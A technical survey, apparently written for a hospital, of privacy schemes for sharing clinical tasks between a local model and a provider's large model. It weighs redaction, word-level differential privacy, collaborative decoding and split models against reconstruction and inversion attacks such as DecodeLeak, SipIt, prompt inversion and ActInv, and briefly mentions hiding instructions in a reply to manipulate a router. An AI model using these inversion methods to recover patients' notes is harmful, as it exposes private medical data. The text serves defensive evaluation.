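The provider's model also generates the questions. A malicious provider could ask for details that the task does not need, or write a program that does more than split text. The hospital should run that program without network access and pass the findings through a gatekeeper before sending them to the provider.

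### Replacing words at random

The schemes above depend on someone or something recognising what is private. Word-level differential privacy avoids this by treating every word as private and replacing each at random. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InferDPT*, draw the replacements with the *exponential mechanism*, which gives candidate y for original word x the probability

Pr[y | x] ∝ exp(ε · u(x, y) / 2)

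Here u is a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how close the two words are in meaning. (The general formula also divides by the largest change in u that a different input could cause, which is 1 here.)

Suppose the word is "stroke" and the candidates are "stroke", "seizure" and "fracture", with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. At ε = 2 their weights are e¹, e^0.5 and e⁰, or 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. At ε = 10 the weights are 148, 12.2 and 1, and the probabilities are about 92, 7.5 and 0.6 per cent, so a provider that assumed the word was unchanged would usually be right.

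The privacy guarantee applies to each word separately. Under basic composition, which adds up the ε of each release, a fifty-word note at ε = 10 per word has a total ε of 500. Even at ε = 2 per word the total is 100, and the resulting bound of e^100 is far too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Any protection for the whole note must therefore come from how hard the replacements are to reverse in practice.

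The chance that the original word survives depends heavily on the number of candidates. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples at ε = 10, "Sam lives in downtown Boston" becomes "Ben lives at urban Boston", with more words changed than the toy calculation would suggest. With a thousand candidates whose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the original word would survive only about 0.5 per cent of the time at the same ε. An older method, CUSTEXT+, allows 20 candidates per word by default. Tong and colleagues could recover 40 per cent of the original words from its output even at ε = 0.01, which they attribute to the short list.

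Their own method, RANTEXT, addresses this by making each word's list of candidate replacements random in length and usually longer. It adds noise to the word's vector, then lists every vocabulary word closer to the original than the noisy vector is. They report an average protection level above 0.90 at ε = 6 against an attacker with ten guesses per word. But their proof compares only words within the same list, and the list itself depends on the original word. The stated ε therefore does not bound what a provider could learn from the choice of list.

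After the large model has continued the altered text, a local model of about 4 gigabytes uses the result to help it continue the original. Tong and colleagues report writing quality comparable to GPT-4's at ε = 3. In open-ended writing, a continuation about the wrong person in the wrong city may still contain usable phrases. The method probably works less well for a question about treatment in which "stroke" has been changed to "fracture". It also discards any token outside a vocabulary of 11,000, which could remove parts of rare drug names, and it sends the writing instruction unaltered.

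### PRISM: noise, sketches and a router

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines several of these ideas. A local router sends low-risk prompts to the large model unaltered and keeps high-risk prompts with the small one. For prompts in between, a local program randomly replaces the sensitive entities, the large model writes a sketch from the altered prompt, and the small model completes the sketch using the original prompt. In the paper's example, a trip to New York in August with Alice becomes a trip to "Bibury Town in 2006 with my friend Monday".

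The program first draws a category for each entity and then a value within that category. With K possibilities it keeps the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others. A sensitivity weight divides the total ε between the two draws. Zhan and colleagues describe giving a sensitive type, such as a name, a larger ε for its category as stronger protection of that category. Their formula does the reverse, because a larger ε means less noise. Take a total ε of 5, three options at each step, and a name whose category gets ε = 4 and whose value gets ε = 1. The true category survives 96 per cent of the time. If it does, the true name survives 58 per cent of the time. This may be a sensible arrangement, since it hides the name more than the fact that there is one, but anyone who sets the weights from the description will get the opposite of what they intended.

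A second weakness, which matters more to the hospital, is that PRISM marks entities for replacement only if the prompt contains a first-person pronoun or a person's name. A note such as "81-year-old retired judge, admitted 3 March, new diagnosis of bipolar disorder" contains neither. The router might still keep the note local because of its risk score, but if it selected the middle option, every entity would leave the hospital unchanged.

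Zhan and colleagues tested 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge, but did not run any attacks. They found that quality stayed fairly stable as ε went from 0.01 (almost random replacement) to 100 (almost no replacement). Either the sketches hardly depend on the entities, or the router sends most prompts elsewhere. Either way, the hospital would lose little quality by choosing a small ε.

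### Quality and leakage compared

The tests use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Scheme and small model | Test | Large model with full text | Scheme | Small model alone | Leakage measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain redaction | Real chat requests | 88.2% | 77.2% | 81.5% (Llama 8B) | Zero by construction |
| PAPILLON, Llama 8B | The same requests | 88.2% | 85.5% | 81.5% | 7.5% of private details |
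| CoGenesis sketch, StableLM 1.6B | Invented writing tasks | 8.85 | 8.48 | 8.30 | None |
| Minions, Llama 3B | Questions on patient records | 74.8% | 70.3% | 34.5% | None |
| PRISM | Prompts in four domains | 8.14 | 6.88 | 5.09 | None |

For the hospital, the more useful comparison is with its own small model, which leaks nothing to the provider, though papers usually emphasise the gap between their scheme and the unprotected large model. Redaction failed that comparison in this test, because GPT-4o-mini did worse with the redacted request than the 8-billion-parameter model did alone with the full one. PAPILLON scored four points higher than the small model but leaked some private details. Minions and PRISM gained much more, but Minions sends findings from the record and PRISM sends some prompts unaltered. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the large model helps most when it sees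 real content.

### Working back from the sanitised text

A text can still identify someone after every name is removed. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a masked record about someone who owns a black dog and walks after dinner. A second record mentions that the owner of the black dog puts out rubbish on Tuesdays. An attacker who links the two learns more about the owner's habits, and anyone who knows the dog can identify the owner. Clinical notes contain many such details, such as an unusual job, a rare disease or an accident reported in the local paper. A leakage score that counts only names and dates would rate the dog owner's masked record as fully private.

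Random replacement also leaves context that a language model can use to recover the original text. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes an attack on word-level differential privacy. The attacker runs the same sanitiser, at the same ε, over three texts of its own. It then gives a large model the three pairs of sanitised and original text as examples, adds the victim's sanitised text, and asks for the original. The attack needs no training and no access to the hospital's machine, and it works with off-the-shelf models such as Llama 3.3 70B. The provider already has a large model and may well know the algorithm, so the hospital should assume that the provider can carry out this attack. A successful reconstruction would be consistent with the differential privacy guarantee, which is very weak for a whole note once the ε of every word is added up.

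Repeated requests leak more information. If the hospital sends the same note fifty times with fresh noise at ε = 2, the three candidates in the earlier example will appear about 25, 15 and 9 times, and the most frequent one is probably the original. Reusing the first sanitised version avoids this but makes the requests easy to link. The provider can also link requests that use placeholders by matching account, time and medical details, even if the labels change. PAPILLON's test used single requests only, so it could not detect this kind of leak.

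Private details can also leak through conversation history. Yuan and colleagues point out that moving a conversation from one model to another means sending the earlier dialogue too. A router that checks each turn separately might keep three sensitive turns local, classify the fourth as harmless, and send it to the provider with the first three attached. The router should check everything that would be sent, including the history.

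The hospital can test for these leaks before using real records. It could write notes about invented patients, run whole conversations through the scheme, and give a strong language model all the outgoing traffic and a list of candidate patients. It would then compare the share of patients the model identifies correctly with the share expected from guessing. This comparison can reveal whether details other than names identify patients, which a count of leaked names would miss.

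The router's choices can reveal private information. Under PRISM, a provider that sees a run of ordinary questions, then one with odd substitutions, then nothing can infer that the subject became sensitive, and roughly when. Dummy requests would blur this pattern, at some cost. A fixed rule, such as keeping every question about an individual patient local, would stop the choice from depending on how sensitive that patient's notes are, but the hospital would then get no help from the large model on the questions it wanted help with. An attacker might also threaten both privacy and the answer by manipulating the router into sending a private prompt or by hiding instructions in a reply.

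## Measuring what next-token probabilities and chosen tokens reveal

*Collaborative decoding* lets the large model help with a patient's case without receiving any text about the patient. The provider's large model works from a public question, the hospital's small model works from the same question plus the private notes, and a program combines their next-token distributions to write one answer. The usual combination is a weighted average:

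p = αp_L + (1 − α)p_S

Here p_L is the large model's distribution, p_S is the small model's, and α is the large model's weight, between 0 and 1. The program picks a token from p and appends it to the answer, and both models then predict the next token. The formula assumes the two models share a vocabulary.

In *cloud-side fusion*, the hospital uploads p_S at every step, and the provider computes p and picks the token. The probability variant of CoGenesis works this way, except that the hospital uploads only the small model's highest probabilities. In *edge-side fusion*, the provider sends p_L to the hospital, which computes p and returns only the chosen token. Edge-side fusion therefore exposes more of the provider's model. In either mode, a party that sends false probabilities can steer the answer.

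### One step by hand

Suppose the public question asks which drug to give an unconscious patient. The hospital's notes mention slow breathing and pinpoint pupils, which are signs of opioid poisoning. With α = 0.3 and four possible tokens, the step looks like this:

| Next token | p_L | p_S | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| glucose | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.185 |
| thiamine | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| flumazenil | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
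| naloxone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.590 |

The program picks naloxone, an opioid antidote, although the provider's model gave it only 10 per cent. This unlikely choice leaks information about the small model, even under edge-side fusion. Naloxone beats glucose only if 0.03 + 0.7p_S(naloxone) is greater than 0.15 + 0.7p_S(glucose), so the provider can work out that the small model rated naloxone more than 17 percentage points higher than glucose. Both models had the same question, so the notes are probably the reason, although a small model also disagrees with a large one when it is wrong.

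Under cloud-side fusion, the provider also learns that flumazenil, an antidote to sedatives such as diazepam, was still a possibility. In both modes, the provider sees the finished answer, so protecting the probabilities would not hide a recommendation for naloxone.

### DecodeLeak

Zhang and colleagues built a test called DecodeLeak to measure how much a provider can learn from next-token probabilities and chosen tokens. It uses two sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. MedPriv is based on US medical licensing questions, and CommPriv is based on questions about everyday stories. Each item has a public question with four options, a private passage, and a list of *private evidence*, which are phrases from the passage that are missing from the question and help identify the right option. GPT-5.4 proposed the items and phrases, and people checked them.

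The main experiments paired a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They used α = 0.3, always chose the most probable token, and generated at most 256 tokens. Collaboration improved accuracy. On MedPriv, the pair answered 59.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 44.5 per cent for the better model alone. With a pair of Llama models, with 70 and 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 50.1 to 66.4 per cent.

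The attacker is an honest-but-curious provider, and DecodeLeak measures what it learns in two ways:

1. *Evidence recall* takes the 100 most probable tokens at each step, pools them over the whole answer, and reports the share of the evidence's tokens that are in the pool (ignoring punctuation and words such as "the"). In cloud-side fusion the 100 tokens come from the uploaded p_S. In edge-side fusion the provider never receives p_S, so they come from its own model's distribution, given the question and the answer so far.
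2. *Reconstruction* gives the large model the public question and the list of 100 tokens for each step, and asks it to write out the private passage. The score is the share of the passage's words that appear in the attempt.

| Measure on MedPriv, without a defence | Cloud-side | Edge-side |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence recall, Qwen pair | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Evidence recall, Llama pair | 68.5% | 58.8% |
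| Reconstruction, Qwen pair | 41.1% | 39.2% |

By these measures, the provider learns a good deal from chosen tokens alone. Uploading the full distribution raised the Qwen pair's recall by almost 14 points but reconstruction by only 2. The attacker may have made poor use of the extra tokens, or much of its success may have come from guesses it could have made anyway.

### What the attacker could have guessed

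Recall over 100 candidates per step probably overstates what the provider knows, because the provider doesn't know which candidates come from the notes. A hundred tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643, but over 256 steps there could be up to 25,600 different candidates, or 17 per cent of the vocabulary. The actual number is smaller because the lists overlap.

The evidence also includes some ordinary words. In one MedPriv item about a 70-year-old man with heart failure, it includes "office" and "treatment" alongside his age and the severity of his disease. A model answering almost any medical question might place "treatment" among its top 100 tokens at some point.

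Another problem with edge-side recall is that part of the pool would be there even if the hospital had sent nothing. The provider's first distribution depends only on the public question, and later ones depend on the notes only through the chosen tokens. A baseline would let the large model answer the public question alone and count how much private evidence turns up. Zhang and colleagues do not report this baseline for recall or reconstruction.

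Their results do hint at how much of the recall comes from the notes. At the strongest setting of their edge-side defence, accuracy on MedPriv fell to 20.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent that guessing would give, but recall was still 25.6 per cent. If roughly a quarter of the evidence turns up even when the answer is useless, the notes may account for only about 17 of the 43 points. This estimate is rough because the defence chose tokens that ranked 48th on average at that setting, so the text was nothing like a normal answer, and because the choice of tokens still depended on the notes.

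A hospital can get a baseline by running the same question twice, once with the right patient's notes and once with another patient's. The difference in how much of the right patient's evidence appears in each run is a better estimate of the leak. An identification test is better still. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a list of candidates for the hidden words, then subtracts the success rate possible from background knowledge alone from the attacker's actual rate. With five equally likely candidates, the background rate is 20 per cent, so an attacker who picks correctly 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 40 percentage points.

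### Language model inversion

DecodeLeak may also understate the risk, because its attacker prompts a model that was not trained for the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a better attacker might reconstruct more. Research on *language model inversion*, which recovers a hidden prompt from a model's outputs, suggests that training helps a great deal.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first checked whether a next-token distribution retains traces of earlier text. They replaced one word in a passage with a synonym and compared the distributions for the two versions. The effect on probable tokens faded with distance from the swap, but small differences persisted among improbable ones. To exploit these differences, they ran Llama-2 7B on more than two million prompts, recorded one distribution for each, and trained a 222-million-parameter model to reconstruct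 the prompt from the distribution.

This model recovered 26.6 per cent of unseen prompts exactly, but only 10.5 per cent of programming requests and 6.3 per cent of prompts from human conversations, which were kinds of prompt it had not trained on. Names were difficult to recover, and in one example it got the form of a question right but replaced Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* with Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. An attack on clinical notes might similarly recover the type of case more reliably than the patient's name. The hospital can't count on its model's small size for protection, because inversion worked about equally well on GPT-2 models of different sizes.

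*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) recovers prompts using next-token distributions from many steps instead of one. A model may not use some detail of its prompt until well into the answer, so later steps add information. With 64 steps, the attack recovered 51 per cent of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23 per cent for Morris and colleagues' method. On programming requests it recovered 60 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the best earlier attack.

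Many full distributions would be too bulky to feed to an attack model, so Nazir and colleagues compressed them. If h is the model's last vector and w_i is token i's row in the matrix that turns h into logits, then for any two tokens

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Each pair of probabilities gives one linear equation in the unknown h. If h has D numbers, D + 1 exact probabilities are normally enough to recover it. A 3-billion-parameter model might have D = 3,072 and a vocabulary of 128,256. The probabilities of 3,073 tokens, or 2.4 per cent of the vocabulary, would then reveal as much as the whole distribution.

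This result shows that dropping improbable tokens before upload is a weaker defence than Morris and colleagues' findings suggest. Their attack needed almost all of the distribution, but it filled the gaps with an average value and did not solve for h. A hospital that drops 90 per cent of the vocabulary and sends exact values for the rest gains no protection against the algebraic method. Sending only the top 100 values, as CoGenesis can, does restrict the attack, because it leaves 99 equations for 3,072 unknowns at each step.

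The provider has some advantages over the attackers in these experiments. It knows the public question and the answer so far, so it only has to recover the notes. It can also train its attack on the hospital's exact model if that model is public or if the provider supplied it. Private fine-tuning would make the attack harder. When Nazir and colleagues applied their attack to Llama 2 models it had not trained on, a word-overlap score fell from 84 to 47. Long records should also be harder to recover, since Morris and colleagues limited prompts to 64 tokens.

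Edge-side fusion withholds the small model's distributions, but inversion can also work from text. Nazir and colleagues used a text-only attack for comparison, and it recovered 21 per cent of the Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who sees a single output and knows the model's weights. If the hospital uses a public model, a provider in edge-side fusion is in nearly the same position, except that the text comes from two models. The 39 and 41 per cent reconstruction scores are therefore not an upper limit on what a determined provider could recover.

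### CoVEIL

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, CoVEIL, that decides at each step what the provider may see. It runs on the hospital's machine and needs no training. In cloud-side fusion it computes a score for each of the small model's K most probable tokens:

g(i) = −(1 − α) p_S(i) (1[i = y*] − 1/K) + λ |p_S(i) − p_L(i)|

Here y* is the token that full fusion would choose, and 1[i = y*] is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. The weight λ sets the importance of privacy. The hospital uploads a token's probability only if its score is negative.

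Both parts of the formula are zero or positive for every token except the winning token, y*, so CoVEIL uploads at most one probability per step, that of y*. Even when λ = 0, which gives privacy no weight, recall on MedPriv falls from 56.6 to 13.7 per cent, and accuracy barely changes. This drop accounts for the entire 75.7 per cent reduction that Zhang and colleagues report for MedPriv (they report 87.2 per cent for CommPriv). A much simpler rule, sending only the winning token's probability, would have the same effect.

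Raising λ makes the hospital withhold more. In the naloxone example, with K = 4, the winner's score is −0.42 + 0.7λ. At λ = 1 the score is positive, so the hospital sends nothing and the provider's own choice, glucose, goes into the answer. The rule tends to suppress the small model where the notes made the most difference. Even a missing upload suggests to the provider that the models disagreed.

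A more serious problem with the 13.7 per cent figure is that it counts only the uploaded tokens. The provider also sees the answer, from which it can compute the same lists of 100 tokens that gave 43.0 per cent recall in edge-side fusion. At λ = 0 the hospital reveals each chosen token and its probability, which is strictly more than edge-side fusion reveals, so the true exposure can't be lower than in edge-side fusion. The gap between 13.7 and 43.0 per cent comes from what the test counts in each mode, and a hospital comparing the modes should apply the edge-side attack to both.

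CoVEIL also removes the provider's main reason to prefer cloud-side fusion, which is to keep the distribution p_L to itself. The provider has to send p_L because the hospital needs it to compute the scores.

In edge-side fusion, CoVEIL has to send a token at every step. It picks the one with the lowest value of

p(y*) − p(i) + λ(p_S(i) − p_L(i))

This penalises tokens to which the small model gives a higher probability than the large one does. At λ = 0.5, naloxone scores 0.35 and glucose 0.18, so the defence hides the evidence by selecting glucose instead of the correct answer, naloxone.

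The results show the same conflict. On MedPriv, recall falls from 43.0 to 40.4 per cent while accuracy falls from 59.3 to 56.3. On CommPriv, accuracy falls by nearly four points when recall falls by about one. When recall on MedPriv falls to 34 per cent, accuracy is 44.1, slightly worse than the better model working alone. The hospital might as well stop collaborating at that point, so the edge-side defence is useful only over quite a narrow range.

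Zhang and colleagues state that CoVEIL has no formal guarantee and that its λ is not a privacy budget like ε. CoVEIL's results hold for the attacks they tried.

### Limiting the influence of private text: DP-Fusion and InvisibleInk

DP-Fusion offers a guarantee. Thareja and colleagues designed it to paraphrase documents that contain private details, using a single model. One of their examples is a hospital that wants to let patients query a database of doctors' notes. For one group of private details, such as names, it works as follows:

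1. A detector labels the private tokens.
2. The model computes one distribution, p_pub, with those tokens blanked out, and another, p_priv, with them in place.
3. The program mixes the two as wp_priv + (1 − w)p_pub, with the largest weight w that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of p_pub.
4. It draws the next token at random from the mixture.

The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which for distributions P and Q is

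D₂(P‖Q) = log Σ_i P(i)² / Q(i)

The limit applies in both directions, P to Q and Q to P. With the earlier numbers, where p_pub is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and p_priv is (0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.8), a limit of 0.1 per token allows w to be at most about 0.14. At that value, the probability of naloxone rises from 10 per cent to just under 20 per cent, well short of the 80 per cent that the notes support.

The per-token limits add up over an answer. For 128 tokens the total is 12.8, and converting it to an ordinary ε at δ = 0.001, the value Thareja and colleagues use, adds 6.9. The resulting ε of about 19.7 gives little formal protection. To keep ε at 10, the limit per token would have to be about 0.024, and the probability of naloxone would rise only to 14.7 per cent. A hospital that wants a strong guarantee for a whole answer will get an answer that hardly uses the notes.

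The guarantee also has conditions that are awkward in a clinical setting. It covers only the tokens the detector labels. The proof treats each group of details separately and assumes that one group reveals nothing about another, but an insulin prescription strongly suggests diabetes. It also assumes the attacker sees the sampled tokens and no probabilities. If the hospital uploads the mixture itself, as in cloud-side fusion, a provider with a copy of the small model can compute p_pub and subtract it. The difference, w(p_priv − p_pub), shows exactly how the private details shifted the distribution, up to the scale factor w. DP-Fusion's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to cloud-side fusion, although Zhang and colleagues include it there as a comparison. In edge-side fusion, the hospital would have to sample the token at random, since always taking the most probable one invalidates the proof.

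InvisibleInk, another method in their comparison, limits how much the notes can influence each logit. In the version they tested, the program subtracts the large model's logit from the small model's for every token, clips the difference to a range such as −0.5 to 0.5, adds it back to the large model's logit, and samples. With that range, the notes can change a token's probability by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If the logits are log-probabilities, naloxone rises from 10 per cent to about 22. As with DP-Fusion, the bounds accumulate with each token.

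CoVEIL did better than both in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In cloud-side fusion at about 59 per cent accuracy, recall was 13.4 per cent for CoVEIL, 24.4 for DP-Fusion and 28.3 for CoGenesis, though all three figures leave out what the provider can compute from the answer. In edge-side fusion, CoVEIL was 7.2 per cent more accurate than InvisibleInk when both had a recall of about 33 per cent. At that recall, CoVEIL's accuracy was only 41.4 per cent, again below the better single model, so neither method was worth using there. These comparisons involve one kind of attack. A valid differential privacy bound is worth a lower score because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

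### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Encryption stops a network observer from reading the probabilities and tokens, but the size and timing of packets remain visible. Li and colleagues save bandwidth by restricting the vocabulary to one language. On a machine without a graphics card, the provider sends about 49 kilobytes per token in English-only mode, 64 in Chinese-only mode and 154 in mixed mode. An observer could probably tell from these sizes which language a consultation was in. Padding every message to 154 kilobytes would hide the difference but cancel the bandwidth saving.

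CoVEIL has a similar weakness in cloud-side fusion. At λ = 8 the hospital uploads no probability in 83.3 per cent of steps. If an empty message is shorter than a full one, an observer can tell at which steps the hospital withheld something. Padding every upload to the same length would add very little data, since each contains at most one token number and one probability.

Speculative decoding also creates a timing pattern. In Li and colleagues' system, a user's machine with a graphics card drafts five tokens at a time, and about 85 per cent of them pass the provider's check. If each token had an independent 85 per cent chance, all five would pass in about 45 per cent of rounds. The other rounds would stop early, and the provider would have to recompute. A stock phrase is likely to pass in full, while an unusual drug name may fail. The observer can count the rounds and time the gaps between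 them without decrypting anything.

At this acceptance rate, a 128-token answer takes about 30 rounds, and each round has six possible outcomes, from no accepted tokens to five. In principle, that is enough to distinguish many possible answers. An observer who can run the same models could generate answers for a list of suspected conditions and see which one best matches the recorded pattern. Li and colleagues did not test this attack, and network delays would make the pattern less clear, so its practical success rate is uncertain. The hospital and the provider could prevent it by sending packets of equal size on a fixed schedule, but the schedule would have to allow for the slowest rounds. Speculative decoding cut the time per token from 126 to 96 milliseconds in Li and colleagues' tests, and a fixed schedule would cancel some or all of that gain.

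## Measuring what intermediate layers reveal

In a split model, the hospital runs the first layers of the provider's model and sends the activations to the provider. In the two-part version, the provider runs the remaining layers and picks the next token. In the three-part version, the hospital runs the last layers and picks the token.

In the three-part version, an attack that recovers the notes from activations will also recover the answer, except for its final token. This is because the hospital has to run each token of the answer through its first layers and send the result to the provider before the provider can help with the next one.

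### Why activations are not a disguise

If the hospital looked up the vector for each token and sent those vectors without running any layers, the provider could find each one in its own copy of the lookup table and read the note. Later layers mix in information from earlier tokens, but each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the output keeps much of the original vector. The vector also has plenty of room for the token's identity. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits, and a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 65,536 bits.

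Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a stronger claim. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. They show that, with probability one over the random choice of a model's starting weights, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last token. The proof has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
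2. For every pair of prompts, at least one choice of weights makes the vectors differ, which rules out "zero everywhere".
3. Training by gradient descent cannot squeeze the randomly drawn weights onto the thin set.

The theorem has exceptions. Two tokens with identical vectors in the lookup table would be indistinguishable, and rounding the numbers coarsely can make prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

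Injectivity alone doesn't make inversion easy to compute. The theorem guarantees that vectors from different prompts differ, but not by how much, and it provides no method for recovering a prompt from its vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore calls a model invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice. Trying every possible 100-token text with Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643 would take about 10^518 runs.

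Inversion takes little compute when the attacker has a vector for every position. The vector at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so the attacker can recover the text from left to right. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. For 100 tokens, this takes at most about 15 million checks. They leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work, but a split model sends the vectors for all positions.

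The same search applies to *cached attention states*. Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for each token from its activations, and stores them to avoid recomputing them. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as one way an attacker could obtain the states. The provider of a split model holds the cache for its own layers, so a contract that requires the provider to delete patient text should also require it to delete the cache.

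### The prompt inversion attack

SipIt may have to run the first layers thousands of times for each token, which is slow if the cut is deep. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, narrow the search first. Their attacker is honest-but-curious and knows the weights of every layer before the cut. A provider that supplied the hospital's layers has exactly this knowledge. The attack works as follows:

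1. The attacker starts with random input vectors v and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

   ‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σ_i min_t ‖v_i − E(t)‖²

F is the layers before the cut, A is the activations received, and E(t) is the lookup vector for token t. The first term makes the guess reproduce the activations. The second keeps each v_i close to some real token's vector, because many meaningless inputs also nearly reproduce A.
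2. For each position, the attacker lists the ten tokens closest to v_i and the ten that a separate language model ranks as most likely to come next.
3. Working from left to right, the attacker runs each candidate through the first layers and keeps the one that best matches the activation at that position.

The attack recovered 88.4 per cent of the tokens in airline reviews when Llama-65B was cut after layer 60 of 80. The best earlier method, which trains a decoder to turn sentence vectors back into text, recovered 22.8 per cent. Without the second term and the candidate check, the new attack's accuracy was 38.5 per cent. On medical text, the full attack recovered more than 90 per cent of tokens.

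Names and other key terms were harder to recover, because they often span several tokens and the test counted them only if every token was right. At layer 60, the attack recovered 66 per cent of them. In one review it got nearly every sentence right but turned flight JP650 into "pp250" and the 28th of August into the 8th. A hospital should therefore count the whole identifiers an attack recovers as well as the tokens, though a provider that recovers the rest of a note may be able to identify the patient without the name.

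### ActInv

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simpler attack is enough when the cut is shallow. The attack, ActInv, assumes the same attacker knowledge as Qu and colleagues' attack. Like theirs, it adjusts random input vectors until they reproduce the activations, but it uses no penalty term or second language model. After 2,000 rounds, it replaces each vector with the closest token in the lookup table.

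Fan, Wang and colleagues gave the client the first five layers and tested the ActInv attack on messages between patients and doctors. ActInv recovered 99.3 per cent of the original tokens with Qwen3-8B and 99.5 per cent with Qwen3-30B. It recovered 92.1 per cent with Falcon3-1B, the smallest of the Falcon models, so a larger model gave no extra protection. On general questions with Qwen3-8B, ActInv took 7.2 minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card, or about 200 prompts a day, while Qu and colleagues' attack took 9.6 minutes per prompt.

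Fan, Wang and colleagues state that ActInv inherits the recovery guarantee of the injectivity theorem. This seems wrong, because the theorem covers only sequences of real tokens, while ActInv also searches vectors that correspond to no token. Qu and colleagues' experiment at layer 60 suggests that this difference matters, because a similar method without their additions recovered well under half of the text. ActInv's results are good evidence about cuts after a few layers, which are the ones a hospital can afford, but weaker evidence about deeper cuts.

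### Attackers who know less

The hospital could train a private LoRA adapter for the first layers to keep its part of the model secret, but this offers little protection if the attacker knows the base model's weights. Qu and colleagues tested an attack that alternates between improving its guess at the text while holding its estimate of the adapter fixed, and improving that estimate while holding the text fixed. The attack recovered 85.4 per cent of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a chatbot based on Llama, and 90.5 per cent from a medical model with 30 billion parameters.

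In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) assume an attacker that knows none of the weights. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) describe the method as a classifier that takes the activation at one position and predicts the token there. The attacker needs example activations for which it knows the text. In the hospital's case, a provider might get these from standard letters whose wording it knows.

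Estimates of how well this works vary widely. Fan, Wang and colleagues' version scored 43.1 per cent on Qwen3-8B with the cut after layer five. Noorbakhsh and colleagues' version recovered 88.7 per cent of tokens from medical text on Llama-2-7B with the cut after layer four. The models and texts differed, but the classifier's training probably also contributed to the gap. If a hospital runs its own test and gets a low score, the reason could be that it trained the classifier badly.

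### Split fine-tuning

If the parties train a split model together, gradients cross the boundary as well. In the two-part version, the provider computes the error and sends the gradient back to the hospital, which uses it to update the first layers. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (Akter, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for clinical records. The provider needs each patient's outcome to compute the error, so the hospital has to disclose these labels.

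In the three-part version, the hospital keeps the labels and sends the provider a gradient from the last layers. That gradient can reveal the labels anyway. With the usual training loss L, the gradient for token i's logit is

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In the earlier example, the model gave "opioid", "alcohol" and "sepsis" probabilities of 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 per cent. If the correct token is "sepsis", the gradients are 0.705, 0.260 and −0.965. Only the correct token has a negative value.

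The hospital would normally send the gradient g for the last activations instead of the logits. If its last part is just the output matrix, with a row w_i for each token, then

g = Σ_i p_i w_i − w_correct

The provider supplied the matrix and computed the activations that went into it, so it can work out the sum, subtract g and look up the row that remains. If the hospital keeps more layers or trains them privately, the provider has to estimate this instead. In language-model training, the correct token at each position is the next token of the text, so the gradients can reveal the patient's note even if the hospital has protected the activations.

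A malicious provider could go further. Fan, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on split learning in which attackers reconstructed private inputs with trained inversion networks, specially crafted gradients, or both. During training, the same note also usually passes through the model several times and is exposed each time. If the hospital adds fresh noise on each pass and the first layers hardly change, the provider can average ten passes to reduce the noise by a factor of about three.

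Akter and colleagues limit the size of each activation vector and add noise to it, but they don't claim a differential privacy guarantee. They audit the result by training a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a record was in the training set. This is a useful additional check, but it doesn't test whether the provider can read the record. The weight gradients that federated schemes send need a separate test.

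### Deeper cuts

Moving the cut deeper makes inversion harder, but only slightly in most published tests:

| Attack | Model and text | Cut after layer | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B, airline reviews | 20 / 40 / 60 | 92.0 / 90.5 / 88.4% |
| Classifier, run by Noorbakhsh and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, medical text | 4 / 8 / 12 / 16 | 84.7 / 80.7 / 80.2 / 81.1% |
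| ActInv, with half of each activation set to zero | Qwen3-0.6B, patient messages | 2 / 5 / 7 | 99.6 / 91.2 / 75.8% |

The steep fall in the last row comes from a very small model with a defence already in place, so it probably exaggerates the benefit of depth.

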